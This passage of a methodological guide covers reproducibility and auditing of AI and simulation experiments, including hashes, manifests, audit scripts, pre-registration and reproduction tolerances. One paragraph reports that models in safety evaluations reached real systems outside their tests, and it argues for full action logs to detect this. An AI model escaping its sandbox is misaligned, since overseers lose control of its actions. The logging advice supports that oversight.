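Aguilar Martín's release lists a SHA-256 hash for every committed result file and source file of the paper. Readers can check a downloaded file against the list to detect damage and later edits. Borobia and colleagues also hash the third-party files they analysed, which matters because a publisher can replace a file without changing its name.

A matching hash does not show that a file's contents are correct. The faulty tables of Borobia and colleagues would have passed any hash check. A matching hash also does not show that the stated code produced the file; checking that requires re-running the code. An author could also edit a result and recompute its hash, so the list protects against later changes only if a copy exists that the author cannot alter, such as a dated deposit in a public archive.

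A list of hashes covers only the files on it, so a deleted run leaves no trace. Publishing the plan file before the sweep partly solves this, because readers can then compare the 140 planned cells with the records and ask about any that are missing. Aguilar Martín discloses that one Qwen cell in the ring experiments did not run because the provider credits had run out. Shetty and Braga-Neto committed their main predictions to a repository before the runs, but readers have to request its history to confirm the order.

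For language-model calls, Shetty and Braga-Neto store a hash of the prompt and the provider's request identifier, but neither replaces the text. A reader can use the hash to check that a prompt published later is the one that ran, but nobody can recover the prompt from it. Only the provider can use the identifier to find the call, and only if it still has its own log.

The prompt text matters because it can contain things the experimenter did not intend. The agents in *LLM-IDEA* share a memory of criteria for judging proposals, and the program inserts some of these into later prompts, including those for other runs. In one run, the first call already contained the criterion "Includes per-body properties in model", although the task included inferring such a property. Shetty and Braga-Neto conclude that their seeds were not independent and that their p-values are too low by an unknown amount.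 From hashes alone, a reader could have learned that the prompts differed, but not that one contained a hint.

### Searching old runs for new problems

Complete logs let researchers investigate questions nobody had asked when the runs finished. Borobia and colleagues kept the weights of all 400 networks and ran four of their analyses months later without retraining anything.

In safety evaluations, the new question may be whether a model acted outside the test. In 2026, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems. Scores alone would not reveal such cases, because a model can contact an outside machine whether it passes or fails its task. The log has to contain the model's actions, such as the commands it ran and the addresses it contacted.

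Finding events this rare also requires keeping nearly all the runs. If each case was confined to one run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 2 per cent chance of including any of the three. The sample would have needed about 89,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Keeping only a few example transcripts, or only those with unusual scores, would probably have lost all three.

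### Storage, confidential content and provider terms

Storage is rarely a problem for the cart. An 80-step rollout with position, velocity, action and reward at full precision takes 2,560 bytes, so 30,000 rollouts fit in 77 megabytes. The planner's imagined trajectories take far more space. If it tests 200 plans of 20 steps at each decision and stores three numbers per step, one episode produces about 7.7 megabytes. The seed can regenerate these trajectories, so the author can store a hash and keep the full data only for selected episodes, but should always keep a hosted language model's replies in full.

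Automatic records can expose secrets, such as the access key for a paid service, which may appear in a command line or a dump of environment variables. The script should save only a fixed list of harmless variables and pass keys in a way that isn't recorded. Transcripts may also contain personal data or, in a security evaluation, working attack code. The author can keep the full version in a restricted archive and publish a redacted copy with hashes of both versions, so that an auditor with access to the archive can confirm which file the paper used.

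An ordinary hash does not hide short or predictable content. Someone who knows that a field contains a six-digit patient number can hash all one million possibilities in seconds and find the match. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret that stays in the restricted archive.

A provider's terms may limit what an author can publish or how others may use the outputs, and some services return only a summary of a model's reasoning or omit it. An author should check these conditions before choosing a model for a sweep. If the replies must stay private, the author should state in the paper who can inspect them and how long the archive will keep them. The author should still publish the synthesized programs wherever the terms allow.

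## Tracing every table, figure and claim to code and data

Run records describe experiments, so a reader checking a number printed in a paper also needs to know which formula, result file and run it came from. Authors can lose track of this too. They edit a paper and rerun its experiments for months, so a table can easily keep a value from a run they have since replaced.

### From a printed value back to its run

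In Aguilar Martín's main table for the cart, the row with the wall at 8 contains the value 0.650. It measures the danger of the missing wall, defined as the play cost times the chance that 40 random rollouts all miss the wall:

$$\text{danger}=\text{play cost}\times(1-r)^{40}.$$

To trace the value, a reader has to find five things.

1. The rounding rule. The table prints this value to three decimals.
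2. The analysis script, which contains the formula.
3. The result file, `continuous_reach.json`, with the outcome of 30,000 random rollouts and 20 planning episodes per planner at each wall position.
4. The run that wrote the file, with its record of seeds and settings.
5. The commit that identifies the code.

A check that recomputes results from rounded values can raise false alarms. The same row gives $r$ as 0.0114 and the play cost as 1.030, and multiplying out these printed values gives 0.651 instead of 0.650. The table is still right, because the only whole number of contacts that fits the row is 343 out of 30,000, which makes $r$ 0.011433 and the danger 0.650. A check should therefore start from the stored values and round once, at the end. *Where World Models Break* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which searches for situations that learned simulators predict badly, follows the same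 rule and computes all differences from unrounded values. The rule should also specify how to round ties, because Python formats 0.0625 to three decimals as 0.062 and most spreadsheets show 0.063.

### A manifest and an automatic check

A manifest stores these links in machine-readable form. The entry below is for the cart table, shortened to three wall positions and four columns. The label and file names follow Aguilar Martín's, but the format, hash and commit are invented.

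```json
{
  "tab:danger": {
    "paper": "main.tex",
    "data": "results/continuous_reach.json",
    "data_sha256": "c41e...",
    "script": "scripts/continuous_reach.py",
    "commit": "9d41c07",
    "rows": 3,
    "check": "every value"
  }
}
```

The next script reads the paper's LaTeX source, recomputes every value in the table and fails if any of them differs.

```python
import json, re, sys

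entry = json.load(open("manifest.json"))["tab:danger"]
tex = open(entry["paper"]).read()
table = next(t for t in re.findall(r"\\begin{table}.*?\\end{table}", tex, re.S)
             if r"\label{tab:danger}" in t)
printed = [[v.strip() for v in line.split("&")]
           for line in re.findall(r"^\s*(\d.*?)\\\\", table, re.M)]

def recompute(row):
    r = row["contacts"] / row["rollouts"]
    cost = (row["truth"] - row["no_wall"]) / (row["truth"] - row["random"])
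    return [str(row["wall"]), f"{r:.4f}", f"{cost:.3f}",
            f"{cost * (1 - r)**40:.3f}"]

expected = [recompute(row) for row in json.load(open(entry["data"]))]
if len(expected) != entry["rows"] or printed != expected:
    sys.exit(f"tab:danger\n printed:    {printed}\n recomputed: {expected}")
```

If someone types 0.605 for 0.650, or reruns the sweep and forgets to update the table, the script exits with an error code, so a testing service can reject the change. The script also checks the row count because, if the result file were empty and the search pattern matched no rows, it would be comparing two empty lists and would otherwise pass.

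A script can also write the tables, so that nobody has to type in the numbers. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) has a single command that regenerates four figures and a table from stored records and checks that each is byte-identical to the copy in the manuscript. The paper reports running the command from a fresh copy of the repository with the home directory unavailable, so it could not succeed by finding a stray file there. The stored records are themselves derived, however, and rebuilding them requires either a separate archive of raw readings or new calls to language models, whose outputs vary.

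In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of how AI agents answer questions, the original table scripts read only from one frozen folder. A later table has its own folder and reads the frozen results without changing them. The paper lists a hash for every generated table, and a second run produced identical files. Comparing bytes works well for text files like these but is harder for images, because many plotting programs write the date into the file and a new version of the program may draw the same data slightly differently. It is usually easier to save a figure's plotted values and compare those.

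### How much the audit covers

Aguilar Martín's manifest lists 15 tables and figures and records how closely the numeric audit checks each one.

| Level | Objects | What the audit does | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value | 9 tables | Reads the table from the LaTeX source and compares each value with the result file | Wrong data or a wrong formula |
| Quoted values | 1 table, 4 figures | Compares only the values that the text quotes | An error in a value that nobody quotes |
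| Unaudited | 1 table | Nothing; the author counted the results by hand | Any error |

The unaudited table reports the pendulum's synthesis results. Aguilar Martín discloses this gap, but the paper's closing declarations overstate the audit by describing it as covering every number. The manifest also omits three appendix tables, including the one that counts language-model calls, and a figure showing the return of every episode. A short script could find such omissions by comparing the manifest with every table and figure label in the LaTeX source.

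Checks at the middle level depend on someone choosing what to check. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), an audit of a question-answering benchmark on Mexican regulations, has a script that recomputes a selected list of numbers and fails on any disagreement. The script does not read the manuscript, so it cannot catch an error in a number missing from the list, and the paper states this limit. Another script confirms that every quotation supporting a label appears word for word in the retrieved text.

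Aguilar Martín also verifies which result files the audit reads, using two programs. One searches the audit's source code for file names, and the other runs the audit and logs every file it opens. The two lists must match, but on the first run they did not. The search had missed files that the audit opened through a helper function or selected by a filename pattern, so a manifest based on the search alone would have been incomplete. Matching lists show only that the audit opens the files, not that it tests their contents.

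### Errors behind matching numbers

One of Aguilar Martín's scripts contained an empty test of this kind. The script classifies the synthesized programs by probing their behaviour, but it looked up a value under the wrong name, so its condition for a partial repair (a program that handles only part of the hazard) could never be true. The check ran without an error and found no partial repairs. When Aguilar Martín corrected the name, a headline count changed. Comparing the paper with the result file cannot expose this fault, because both contain the same wrong count.

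The mistake is easy to make in Python. For example, `record.get("patch_1", 0)` returns 0 both when the stored value is 0 and when the record has no field called `patch_1`. Writing `record["patch_1"]` instead stops the program when the field is missing. A check should also be tested on cases with known answers. Aguilar Martín's classifier has a self-test that builds seven artificial programs, including one with no hazard, one with a disc and one with a square, and confirms that each is classified correctly. For the cart table, it is enough to change one printed value and confirm that the script fails.

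A paper can also report correct numbers but state a wrong theorem. Aguilar Martín derived a limit on the number of collisions that can occur under a particular defence. Whenever the planner hits an obstacle that its model did not predict, it stops relying on the model within a fixed distance of that point. The first version of the limit used the covering number, the smallest number of such zones that can cover the whole boundary of the hazard. But collisions need not happen where the zones would cover the boundary most efficiently. Each new collision only has to lie outside all the earlier zones, so the correct quantity is the packing number, the largest number of points that are all farther apart than the zone's radius.

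For example, five zones of radius 1 can cover a straight boundary of length 10, but ten collisions can occur before every point is inside a zone. The mistaken limit would have been half the correct value, and underestimating the number of collisions is dangerous in a safety guarantee. The limit also contained a wrong constant that Aguilar Martín had computed by hand. A reader's question exposed the error, and Aguilar Martín corrected it the same day. The numeric audit could not have found it because no result file contains the correct theorem.

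Theorems need separate checks. Aguilar Martín checks the constants in another proof with a script that uses exact fractions, and compares the proof's formula with volumes estimated by random sampling. The follow-up with the ring also maps the deterministic results, item by item, to proofs checked in Lean, though Lean cannot check whether the formal statement describes the simulator that ran. Some of the checked results also depend on assumptions that Aguilar Martín supports only by measurement.

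A paper sometimes reports the right numbers but describes them incorrectly. The cart preprint attributes 640 language-model calls to "two cells", but according to its own table of calls, they came from two campaigns of 20 cells each. A program that compares numbers would miss this error.

Two estimates of the same quantity can also differ even when both are reported correctly. The ring preprint gives the probability that a random rollout touches the ring as 0.0312, from 30,000 rollouts, and as 0.045, from 400. Each value matches its own result file, and the difference could be sampling error, but it affects later calculations. The probability that 40 rollouts all miss the ring is 28 per cent with the first value and 16 per cent with the second. Aguilar Martín prints both values with their sample sizes, so readers can see that calculations should use the one from the larger run.

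A matching number does not prove that a reproduction is valid. In *ReproBridge*, where AI agents rebuild published results, one automated auditor rejected 63 of 805 numerically matching outcomes from Claude Sonnet 4.6 as invalid, and another auditor rejected 41 of the same 805.

### What the author predicted in advance

Papers also include claims about the history of the research, for instance that the author predicted a result before running the experiment. Readers reasonably give more weight to a successful prediction than to an explanation found afterwards, so these claims should be traced to a dated plan, just as numbers are traced to code and data.

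Aguilar Martín keeps a ledger that compares the paper with a design document dated 6 July 2026. The ledger gives a total of 14 items predicted before the runs and confirmed as specified, but the printed list has only 13. The missing item may be a contingency described separately in the text. Another 15 items were added in response to results: five repairs of problems found in review, five experiments to test explanations of an observed result, three later analyses and two mixed cases. Ten theoretical results also came after the data.

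Results predicted in advance are more credible than exploratory ones, and nearly all the predictions concern the cart and the pendulum. The design document listed the patch field only as an option and contained no predictions about it. Aguilar Martín built the patch-field campaign eleven days later in response to a review. After the language models failed to write the rule for a circular patch, Aguilar Martín tried a square one to test whether curvature was the problem, and the models failed again. This is a fair test of the curvature explanation, but Aguilar Martín formed that explanation after seeing the first failure and advises readers to treat all results on two-dimensional hazards as exploratory.

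The predictions also differ in strength. One prediction in the plan was that about 60 per cent of the cart's samples would contain no contact with the wall, which the data could have contradicted. The contingency concerned whether a language model would write the wall rule when the sample did contain a contact. Under the plan, either outcome counted as a finding, so no result could have counted against it. Aguilar Martín describes this contingency as the paper's strongest claim to prior specification, and it does show that the question came before the answer.

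Aguilar Martín then searched the manuscript for statements about how the work was done and found ten. Dated records supported seven. An eighth described a statistical procedure as fixed before the data, and its argument held without a dated record. The other two had no support, so Aguilar Martín withdrew them.

- The paper had called a concern about a changed reward "the pre-registered risk". No dated text mentioned the concern before the result, so the paper now refers to the risk recorded with the script.
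- For the patch field, the paper had stated that "we predicted partial repair". The code for detecting partial repair was in the same commit as the run, but the sentence first appeared a day after the measurement. The revised text claims only that the experiment could detect partial repair and that none occurred.

Anyone can do the same search for words such as "predicted", "pre-registered" and "expected", and ask for a dated source for each claim that uses them. This takes far less time than auditing the tables.

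### What repository dates can prove

Most of these dates come from Git, the usual version-control system. Git takes a commit's date from the author's computer, and the author can set it to any value. A date in a private repository is therefore the author's claim about when something happened.

The order of commits is harder to alter once someone else has a copy. Each commit's hash depends on its files, its date and the previous commit's hash, so nobody can insert a plan into an existing history without changing every later hash. If an outside archive received the hash before the experiment, its record proves that the plan existed by then. The author may still have run trials beforehand, because trial runs appear in the history only if someone commits them.

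*Computation, not weight access* (2026), which tests language models as auditors of medical prediction networks, lists when each plan was committed and when its first run started. One experiment began two minutes after its commit and another more than two and a half hours after. For at least three, the two times fall in the same minute. This would happen if a researcher committed a finished plan and immediately started the script, but readers cannot tell from times given to the minute which came first. The repository is also private, so readers have to trust the printed table.

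*A Structural Dynamics Graph World Model* (2026) has a manifest that records a hash, the generating command and the time for every result. Its authors acknowledge that they did not deposit the hash of their settings with a third party before seeing the results. They think their record limits selective reporting but does not rule out fabrication. However, it limits selective reporting only if they kept every earlier version, since someone could try three sets of settings and record only the best.

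An author can avoid most of this doubt by depositing the plan, or just its hash, with a service such as the Open Science Framework or Zenodo before the first run. The service records a date that the author does not control. For a small simulation, this takes a few minutes.

### Sorting by claim or by type of evidence

A manifest sorted by table suits a reader who doubts a number. Someone who doubts a conclusion may need a different arrangement.

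*False Fixed Points* (Okutomi, 2025) examines whether language models' confident errors are easy to dislodge, and sorts its three main claims by the strength of their evidence. The first is a theoretical framing, the second is a negative result from measurements inside three models, and the third concerns the effect of letting a model decline to answer. A separate table marks one proposed index as a future target that nobody has measured, so readers know not to look for its data. The inputs for the third claim are two frozen files, one with 532 questions and the other with GPT-4.1-mini's responses. The analysis uses the stored responses because the provider may change the model.

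Even when inputs are frozen, a paper may take the same number from more than one calculation. Okutomi reports a correlation of 0.71 between a risk score and the benefit of allowing the model to decline. The paper gives the lower end of the 95 per cent interval as 0.14 in one place, 0.12 in another and 0.13 in a third. The interval comes from random resampling, so separate calculations with different seeds would explain the discrepancy. The discrepancy does not affect the conclusion, but linking all three places to one stored result would have prevented it.

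Shi and colleagues sort their experiments by type of evidence. Their protocol map has separate rows for finding failures, repeating them on new seeds, testing nearby situations and comparing parts of the search method, and they do not pool measurements across rows. The search reached an average best score of 1.572, and the selected failures averaged 1.311 when repeated on new seeds. The difference of about a sixth does not measure a loss on repetition, because the two figures come from different sets of candidates and only the search score includes a penalty for inactive episodes. The valid comparison for 1.311 is 1.186, the score of an ordinary starting position on the same new seeds.

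For each discovered failure, Shi and colleagues also record an identifier, the exact input, the seeds, the loss for every seed and the order of the search. They add follow-up measurements only after the search has ended, so the measurements cannot influence which failures are selected. A cart experiment could separate its records in the same way, with different folders for the random rollouts, the acceptance tests and the planning episodes. The manifest would then list the table and type of evidence for each result.

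### A release that could not produce its results

Agents4Science's *Detailed Code Audit Report* on submission 213 describes a release in which many of the links between the paper and its code and data were broken. Agents4Science is a conference for research done largely by AI agents, and the submission uses reinforcement learning to choose investments in office buildings. Its main script looks for two files in the `datasets` folder, but they are in the folder above. The release contains none of the six result files or two trained networks promised in the reproducibility statement. Another script cannot start because of an indentation error, and the parameter file has 11 entries, but the code needs more than 30. The network has 20 inputs in the paper but 14 in the code.

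The most serious fault is in the evaluation. To choose the best action, the code skips the network's two hidden layers and applies only the last layer. The audit report concludes that the published results may not reflect what the network learned. By the report's own figures, however, the code should stop with an error at this step, because the last layer expects 64 inputs and the state has 14. The published results would then have to come from another version of the code, which nobody can identify without the missing files. The report still calls the core research likely valid, but nothing in the release could confirm that.

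Running the main script once on a fresh copy would have revealed the wrong path, and checking that every file in a manifest exists would have revealed the eight missing ones. Conferences can ask for links from results to code and data at submission. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes a procedure in which authors fill in one row for each experimental table or figure in the main text, stating separately whether the data are available and how much of the result the submitted files can reproduce. An AI agent then runs the code where it can and compares the output with the paper. In a simple example, the code gives 0.64 and 0.36 where the table has 0.80 and 0.60. The code's values are the squares of those in the table, so the table may report correlations while the code computes squared correlations.

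### Archived releases and changing branches

A manifest helps readers trace results only while the files it points to remain available and unchanged. Aguilar Martín's code is on a branch in a public repository, and a branch always points to its latest commit, so a reader who downloads it next year may get different scripts from those that produced the paper. Aguilar Martín acknowledges that the project still lacks an archived release with a DOI, the kind of permanent identifier journals give articles.

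A tag gives a commit a name, such as `v1.0`, but the owner can move or delete the tag, or remove the repository. A full commit hash always identifies the same files, but citing it doesn't keep them available. An archive such as Zenodo stores its own copy and assigns it a DOI. *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting* (2026) archives version 1.1.0 of its code this way. Zenodo issues one DOI for each version and another that always leads to the newest, and a paper should cite the DOI for the version it used. Authors can reserve the DOI before uploading, so that the archived manuscript already contains it.

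The deposit should include the result files, synthesized programs and model replies as well as the code. The licence also affects who can test the work. The retail paper's licence prohibits industry and commercial use of the code without written approval, even inside a company, so an engineer at a firm would need permission before testing the code. Aguilar Martín's code and results have licences that allow anyone to run, change and redistribute them.

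### Keeping the links up to date

Tracing results this way creates work whenever the paper changes. A new column in the cart table would break the script above, and someone would have to update it before the deadline. This failure is useful because the author finds out at once, whereas untested links go out of date without warning.

Aguilar Martín's appendix often refers to the code by line number, for example to show where the program sets a seed. Adding one line near the top of a file would make every reference to a later line in that file wrong. Without an archived release, readers cannot easily recover the version the line numbers apply to. References to function names last longer, and line numbers are reliable only when given with a commit. The manifest also marks seven running times as unverified estimates, because the scripts do not record how long they take. The author could fix this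 with a few lines of code, but would then have to run the experiments again.

Generating the manifest with a program, as Aguilar Martín does, removes much of the copying. The audit can also run after every edit to the paper, because it reads stored results instead of repeating the experiments, which took at least 10.8 hours.

If time is short, the author should first audit the numbers in the abstract and conclusion, because readers are most likely to repeat them. The tables behind those numbers come next, then claims about prediction. Everything else can wait, as long as it is listed as unaudited in the manifest.

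## Reproducing someone else's experiment and judging the result

An author's audit can show that the printed numbers match the author's own files. Someone else still has to check whether the files, the code and the description lead to the same result without the author's help. Some checks take minutes and others take weeks, so it makes sense to start with the quick ones. Finding a wrong result file early can prevent an unnecessary re-implementation.

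### Seven steps in order of cost

| Step | What agreement supports | What disagreement could mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rebuild tables and figures from the stored results | The paper reports the released data correctly | An outdated table, the wrong result file, a changed plotting program |
| 2. Replay the stored programs | These programs earn the published scores and returns | Changed software, a missing setting, an error in the scoring code |
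| 3. Re-run a sample of simulation cells with the original seeds | The released code and settings produce the stored results | An unrecorded setting, another version of the code, uncontrolled thread order |
| 4. Re-run cells with new seeds | The result does not depend on the published seeds | Ordinary sampling variation, too few seeds, selective reporting |
| 5. Change the machine or the integrator | The result does not depend on one platform or update rule | Rounding near a threshold, a numerical artefact |
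| 6. Draw new programs from the language model | The model still writes such programs at about the published rate | Sampling variation, a changed model or service, a different prompt |
| 7. Re-implement the experiment from the paper | The description is sufficient, and a bug in the original code is an unlikely cause of the result | An ambiguous description, a bug in either program, a false result |

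A reviewer should explain each disagreement with the published results before moving on. For example, if a software change prevents the stored programs from reproducing their published returns, it could also distort the results of programs newly sampled from the language model, and the reviewer might wrongly blame the model.

In a large sweep, a random sample of cells can easily miss a local fault. If 10 of 140 cells are wrong, a random sample of 20 misses all 10 about 20 per cent of the time.

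Many releases do not include enough to both reproduce an experiment and judge the result. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, found that 83 per cent of the systems come with code but only 38 per cent with seeds and execution traces. Without the seeds, a reviewer can run the code but cannot tell whether a slightly different result comes from an error or from random variation.

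A reviewer can also mistake rebuilding the figures for re-running the experiment. In *Stress Testing Control Loops in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Mandrioli, Shin and colleagues (2025) explain how to reproduce their tests of controllers for a drone, an electric motor and a light aircraft, and they supply stored output because the tests take a long time. Their main scripts use this output if it is in the right folder and otherwise run all the tests. A reviewer who unpacks the data and then starts the main script therefore only rebuilds the figures, even though the same command is used for a full re-run. Removing the stored output first makes the script run the tests.

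*Countering reproducibility issues in mathematical models with software engineering techniques* treats reproducing a study's conclusions as a separate task from reproducing its numbers, and calls it inferential reproducibility. For example, a reviewer could reproduce every return in the cart experiment and still object to the phrase "worse than random", because the planner whose model lacked the wall usually beat random actions.

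### Setting tolerances for the cart

The reviewer should write down what counts as agreement before running anything, because almost any result can look close enough afterwards. For the cart with its wall at 8, the list could look like this.

| Step | Quantity | Published value | Accept if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild | Every table value that the audit covers | As printed | Identical at the printed precision |
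| Replay | A stored program without the wall: transitions matched | 3,200 of 3,200 | Identical |
| Original seeds | Random rollouts that reach the wall | 343 of 30,000 | Exactly 343 |
| New seeds | Share of 30,000 new rollouts that reach the wall | 1.14% | 0.97% to 1.31% |
| New machine | Average return with the true dynamics | 17.772246981024 | Within $10^{-9}$, with the same contacts |
| New programs | Wall-free samples that lead to an accepted program without the wall | 20 of 20 | At least 16 of 20 |
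| Re-implementation | Play cost | 1.03 | 0.9 to 1.1 |

Rebuilding takes two commands, one to draw the figures from the stored results and one to run the numeric audit. Aguilar Martín wrote both, so a reviewer should also recompute a few of the main values independently.

The range for new seeds extends 0.17 percentage points either way. Like the margin for repeating the Block replays, it allows for chance in both the old and the new estimate. The limit of 16 for new programs comes from Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions. If the original experiment gave 20 out of 20, a repetition with 15 out of 20 would differ significantly at the 5 per cent level, but one with 16 would not. The range for the play cost is a judgement, since a new implementation may use a somewhat better or worse planner.

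Tolerances can also be too strict. The published return of 17.77 is slightly high because of the particular 20 starting positions used, and new ones should give an average nearer 17.70. A reviewer who accepted only values within 0.05 of 17.77 would probably reject a correct reproduction.

Running the sweeps on a second machine would provide new evidence, because Aguilar Martín used only one, an Intel Mac with Python 3.12.8. Aguilar Martín recommends first comparing the returns, printed to twelve decimals, because they are the most sensitive to a different mathematical library. The cart's motion does not depend on that library, but its reward does, because the reward curve uses an exponential. If the returns differ by more than $10^{-9}$, the reviewer should look for the first action on which the two runs disagree. The follow-up with the ring needs a separate environment. Aguilar Martín tagged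 its code as `paper3-v1` and included a list of installed packages for Python 3.13.7. The other test at this stage is to swap the solver, which should barely change the cart's contact rate.

Someone re-implementing the experiment is likely to go wrong at the planner. "Random shooting" could mean choosing a new random action for every step of a candidate plan. Aguilar Martín found that this removes the effect, because the random pushes largely cancel out and no plan reaches a distant reward. The planner then ranks its candidates the same whether or not its model includes the wall. The published planner holds each random action for several steps and also tries constant pushes to the left and right. A reviewer who missed this could write bug-free code, find no difference between the two models, and wrongly conclude that the original result was false.

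If the exact numbers differ, the reviewer can still check the main pattern. Moving the wall from 2 to 10 should cut the share of random rollouts that reach it from about 32 per cent to 0.24 per cent, while the play cost stays near 1. Reproducing this pattern establishes relational equivalence, the loosest of the three grades, which is enough to support the claim that a wall can become hard to find without becoming less harmful.

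### Half of 455 biology models

Some of the best evidence on how often re-implementation succeeds comes from systems biology. In *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling*, Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce 455 published models of biological processes from 152 journals. The models are ordinary differential equations without random numbers or training, so they should be easier to reproduce than most AI experiments.

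Curators of BioModels, a public repository, encoded each model in the Systems Biology Markup Language (SBML), a shared file format, or checked the authors' own SBML file against the paper. They then simulated the model in different software from that used in the paper. They counted a model as reproduced if at least one of the main simulation figures matched, allowing for small deviations that did not affect the paper's conclusion.

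| Outcome | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced directly | 233 | 51% |
| Reproduced after the curators corrected an error | 40 | 9% |
| Reproduced with the authors' help | 13 | 3% |
| Not reproduced | 169 | 37% |

The curators could sometimes guess the correction. They found terms with the wrong sign, misplaced decimal points, and concentrations given in micromoles instead of nanomoles. For 90 models where guessing failed, they tried to contact the authors. Only 27 replied, and 13 of their models then worked.

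Tiwari and colleagues identified a cause for 99 of the 169 failures. Parameter values were missing for 52 models and initial conditions for 44, and 36 had inconsistent equations. Some models had more than one of these problems. The curators never found out what was wrong with the other 70.

The shared format, SBML, helped little, if at all. Of the 66 models submitted in SBML, 37 (56 per cent) could be reproduced directly, compared with 50 per cent of the rest, and this difference could easily be due to chance. SBML lets different programs read the same model, but it doesn't supply missing parameters or correct wrong ones.

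Curators were less likely to select models that looked irreproducible at first glance, so Tiwari and colleagues think the true failure rate is probably higher. The success criterion was also lenient, since one matching figure is weak evidence that the others match. A stricter test would have taken much longer, and each model already took about a week.

### Rebuilding simulations from control papers

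Language models can now do some of this work. *RESCORE* (Bhat, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they could rebuild simulations from papers at the IEEE Conference on Decision and Control. The study began with the 500 papers that made up the 100 most cited from each year between 2021 and 2025. To qualify, a paper had to state all its parameters, include a clear simulation figure, and not depend on hardware, outside simulators, private data or neural-network training. A language model screened the papers and an expert reviewed its selection, which left 221. Of those, 27 dropped out because their material exceeded the model's input limit.

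For each of the remaining 194 papers, an expert spent about 20 minutes marking the important equations, parameters and target figure. GPT-5.2 then worked in three roles. The Analyzer transcribed the equations and described the figure, the Coder wrote and ran a Python simulation, and the Verifier compared the new figure with the published one. If the two figures differed, the Verifier suggested corrections and the Coder tried again, up to eight times.

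The Verifier confirmed a match for 79 of the 194 papers that entered the loop, which gives the reported recovery rate of 40.7 per cent. Those 79 are 15.8 per cent of the original 500 papers, although many of the excluded papers had no simulation that this method could attempt.

Two human experts also scored the figures from 1 to 4, where 3 meant that the main behaviour was right and 4 that there was no visible difference. Their average score was at least 3 for 62 papers, or 32.0 per cent. Twenty of the 79 papers that the Verifier had accepted scored below 3. A single attempt without feedback averaged at least 3 for only 20.6 per cent of papers, so the corrections helped considerably by this measure too.

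One of the successful cases was a safety filter for a car that follows another car. The filter overrides the normal controller when a function $h$ of the distance $D$ and speed $v$ would fall below zero. GPT-5.2's first program confused two similar functions from the paper:

$$h_{\text{wrong}}=0.6\,(D-5)-v,\qquad h_{\text{correct}}\approx0.599\,(D-1)-v.$$

At 15 metres per second, the wrong function requires a gap of 30 metres and the correct one about 26. The filter therefore intervened too early, and the car followed the same path as it did with a controller whose settings were already safe. The first program also made the lead car brake abruptly, so it stopped too soon in the reconstructed figure. In the paper, the lead car braked gradually, held the braking and then eased off.

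Both errors were visible in the figure, and the second program corrected them. Comparing only the safety verdicts could have missed the wrong function, because that function keeps the cars further apart than the correct one does.

Other errors can leave the figure looking plausible. Bhat and colleagues found that the Coder sometimes replaced a paper's optimisation problem with a simpler one, or a network of independent controllers with a central controller. A matching figure is also weaker evidence when the program has been corrected until it matches, and the cart's acceptance test has the same weakness. A reviewer could hold back a second figure from the paper and compare the program's output with it only once the program is final.

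Bhat and colleagues conclude that only 44.2 per cent of the 500 papers gave enough parameters for recovery, but this is the share that passed all the selection criteria (221 papers). Some of the others failed because they trained neural networks or contained no simulation, so the figure does not measure how often authors leave out parameters. The claimed tenfold saving in time is an estimate, since nobody timed people reproducing the same papers.

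### Twelve completed replications

Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, report a much higher success rate but define success differently. They gave a coding agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, four papers on machine learning for physical systems. Two train neural networks to satisfy differential equations, one finds short equations that fit data, and one infers physical fields with Bayesian statistics. The agent tried to replicate each paper three times, without access to the authors' code or its own earlier attempts.

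In each run, the agent divided the paper into targets, such as a reported error, a figure or the form of an equation. For each target, it wrote an acceptance rule, ran an experiment and compared the outcome with the paper. A separate program checked that the records were complete and that the agent had not copied a figure from the paper. A run counted as complete only when the agent had matched every target and written a report. All twelve runs were completed, with 158 targets in total, and each took between 1.2 and 13 hours.

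The result depends on the agent's own list of claims and its own rules for judging them. The checking program can confirm that a rule exists and that the agent recorded a comparison, but it cannot check whether the rule is strict enough or the list contains every important claim. The workflow includes a final step for finding omitted claims, but the agent still divided one paper into 8 targets in two runs and 25 in the third, mainly because the third run counted the panels of a figure separately. A score of 25 out of 25 on that paper is therefore not necessarily better than 8 out of 8.

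The acceptance rules varied too. Hans and Bilionis compared 50 claims across repeated runs, and for 14 of them the agent did not always choose the same type of rule. It might require a number to match in one run and only a general pattern to match in another.

Hans and Bilionis then set fixed thresholds for 13 numerical claims, which gave 39 comparisons over the three runs. The agent's results met the threshold in 37. The two that failed had errors of 4.8 per cent against a limit of 1 per cent, and 16.4 per cent against a limit of 10 per cent. Both still counted as matched in their own runs. The 10 per cent limit was generous, as the original paper reported errors below 5 per cent on clean data. At a 5 per cent limit, at least one more result, with an error of 7.3 per cent, would have failed.

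The study shows that an agent can rebuild much of these four papers and keep an inspectable record of the work, but not that it can replicate whatever paper it is given. Some of these methods are well known and have public code, which GPT-5.4 may have seen in training even though the agent could not consult it during the runs. A stronger test would have someone else fix the claims and thresholds before the agent starts, and would include papers published after the model's training.

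### What conferences check

Several conferences on control and verification have other people run the authors' code. HSCC, a conference on hybrid systems (systems like the cart that combine smooth motion with sudden changes), first tried such a review in 2014. Independent reviewers test whether they can repeat a paper's computational results, and authors who take part are mentioned in the proceedings and can win an award. HSCC argues that the effort also benefits the authors' laboratory, because new members can repeat the work after the original author has left.

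ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for programs that verify such systems, has automated much of the process. Holzinger and Ladner (2026) describe the current procedure in *ARCH-COMP’26 Repeatability Evaluation Report*. Authors submit their program with scripts and a Dockerfile, which contains the instructions for building its container. The organisers' server builds the container, runs the program, shows the authors the results and log, and stores everything in a public archive. Running all the programs on the same hardware also makes their running times comparable.

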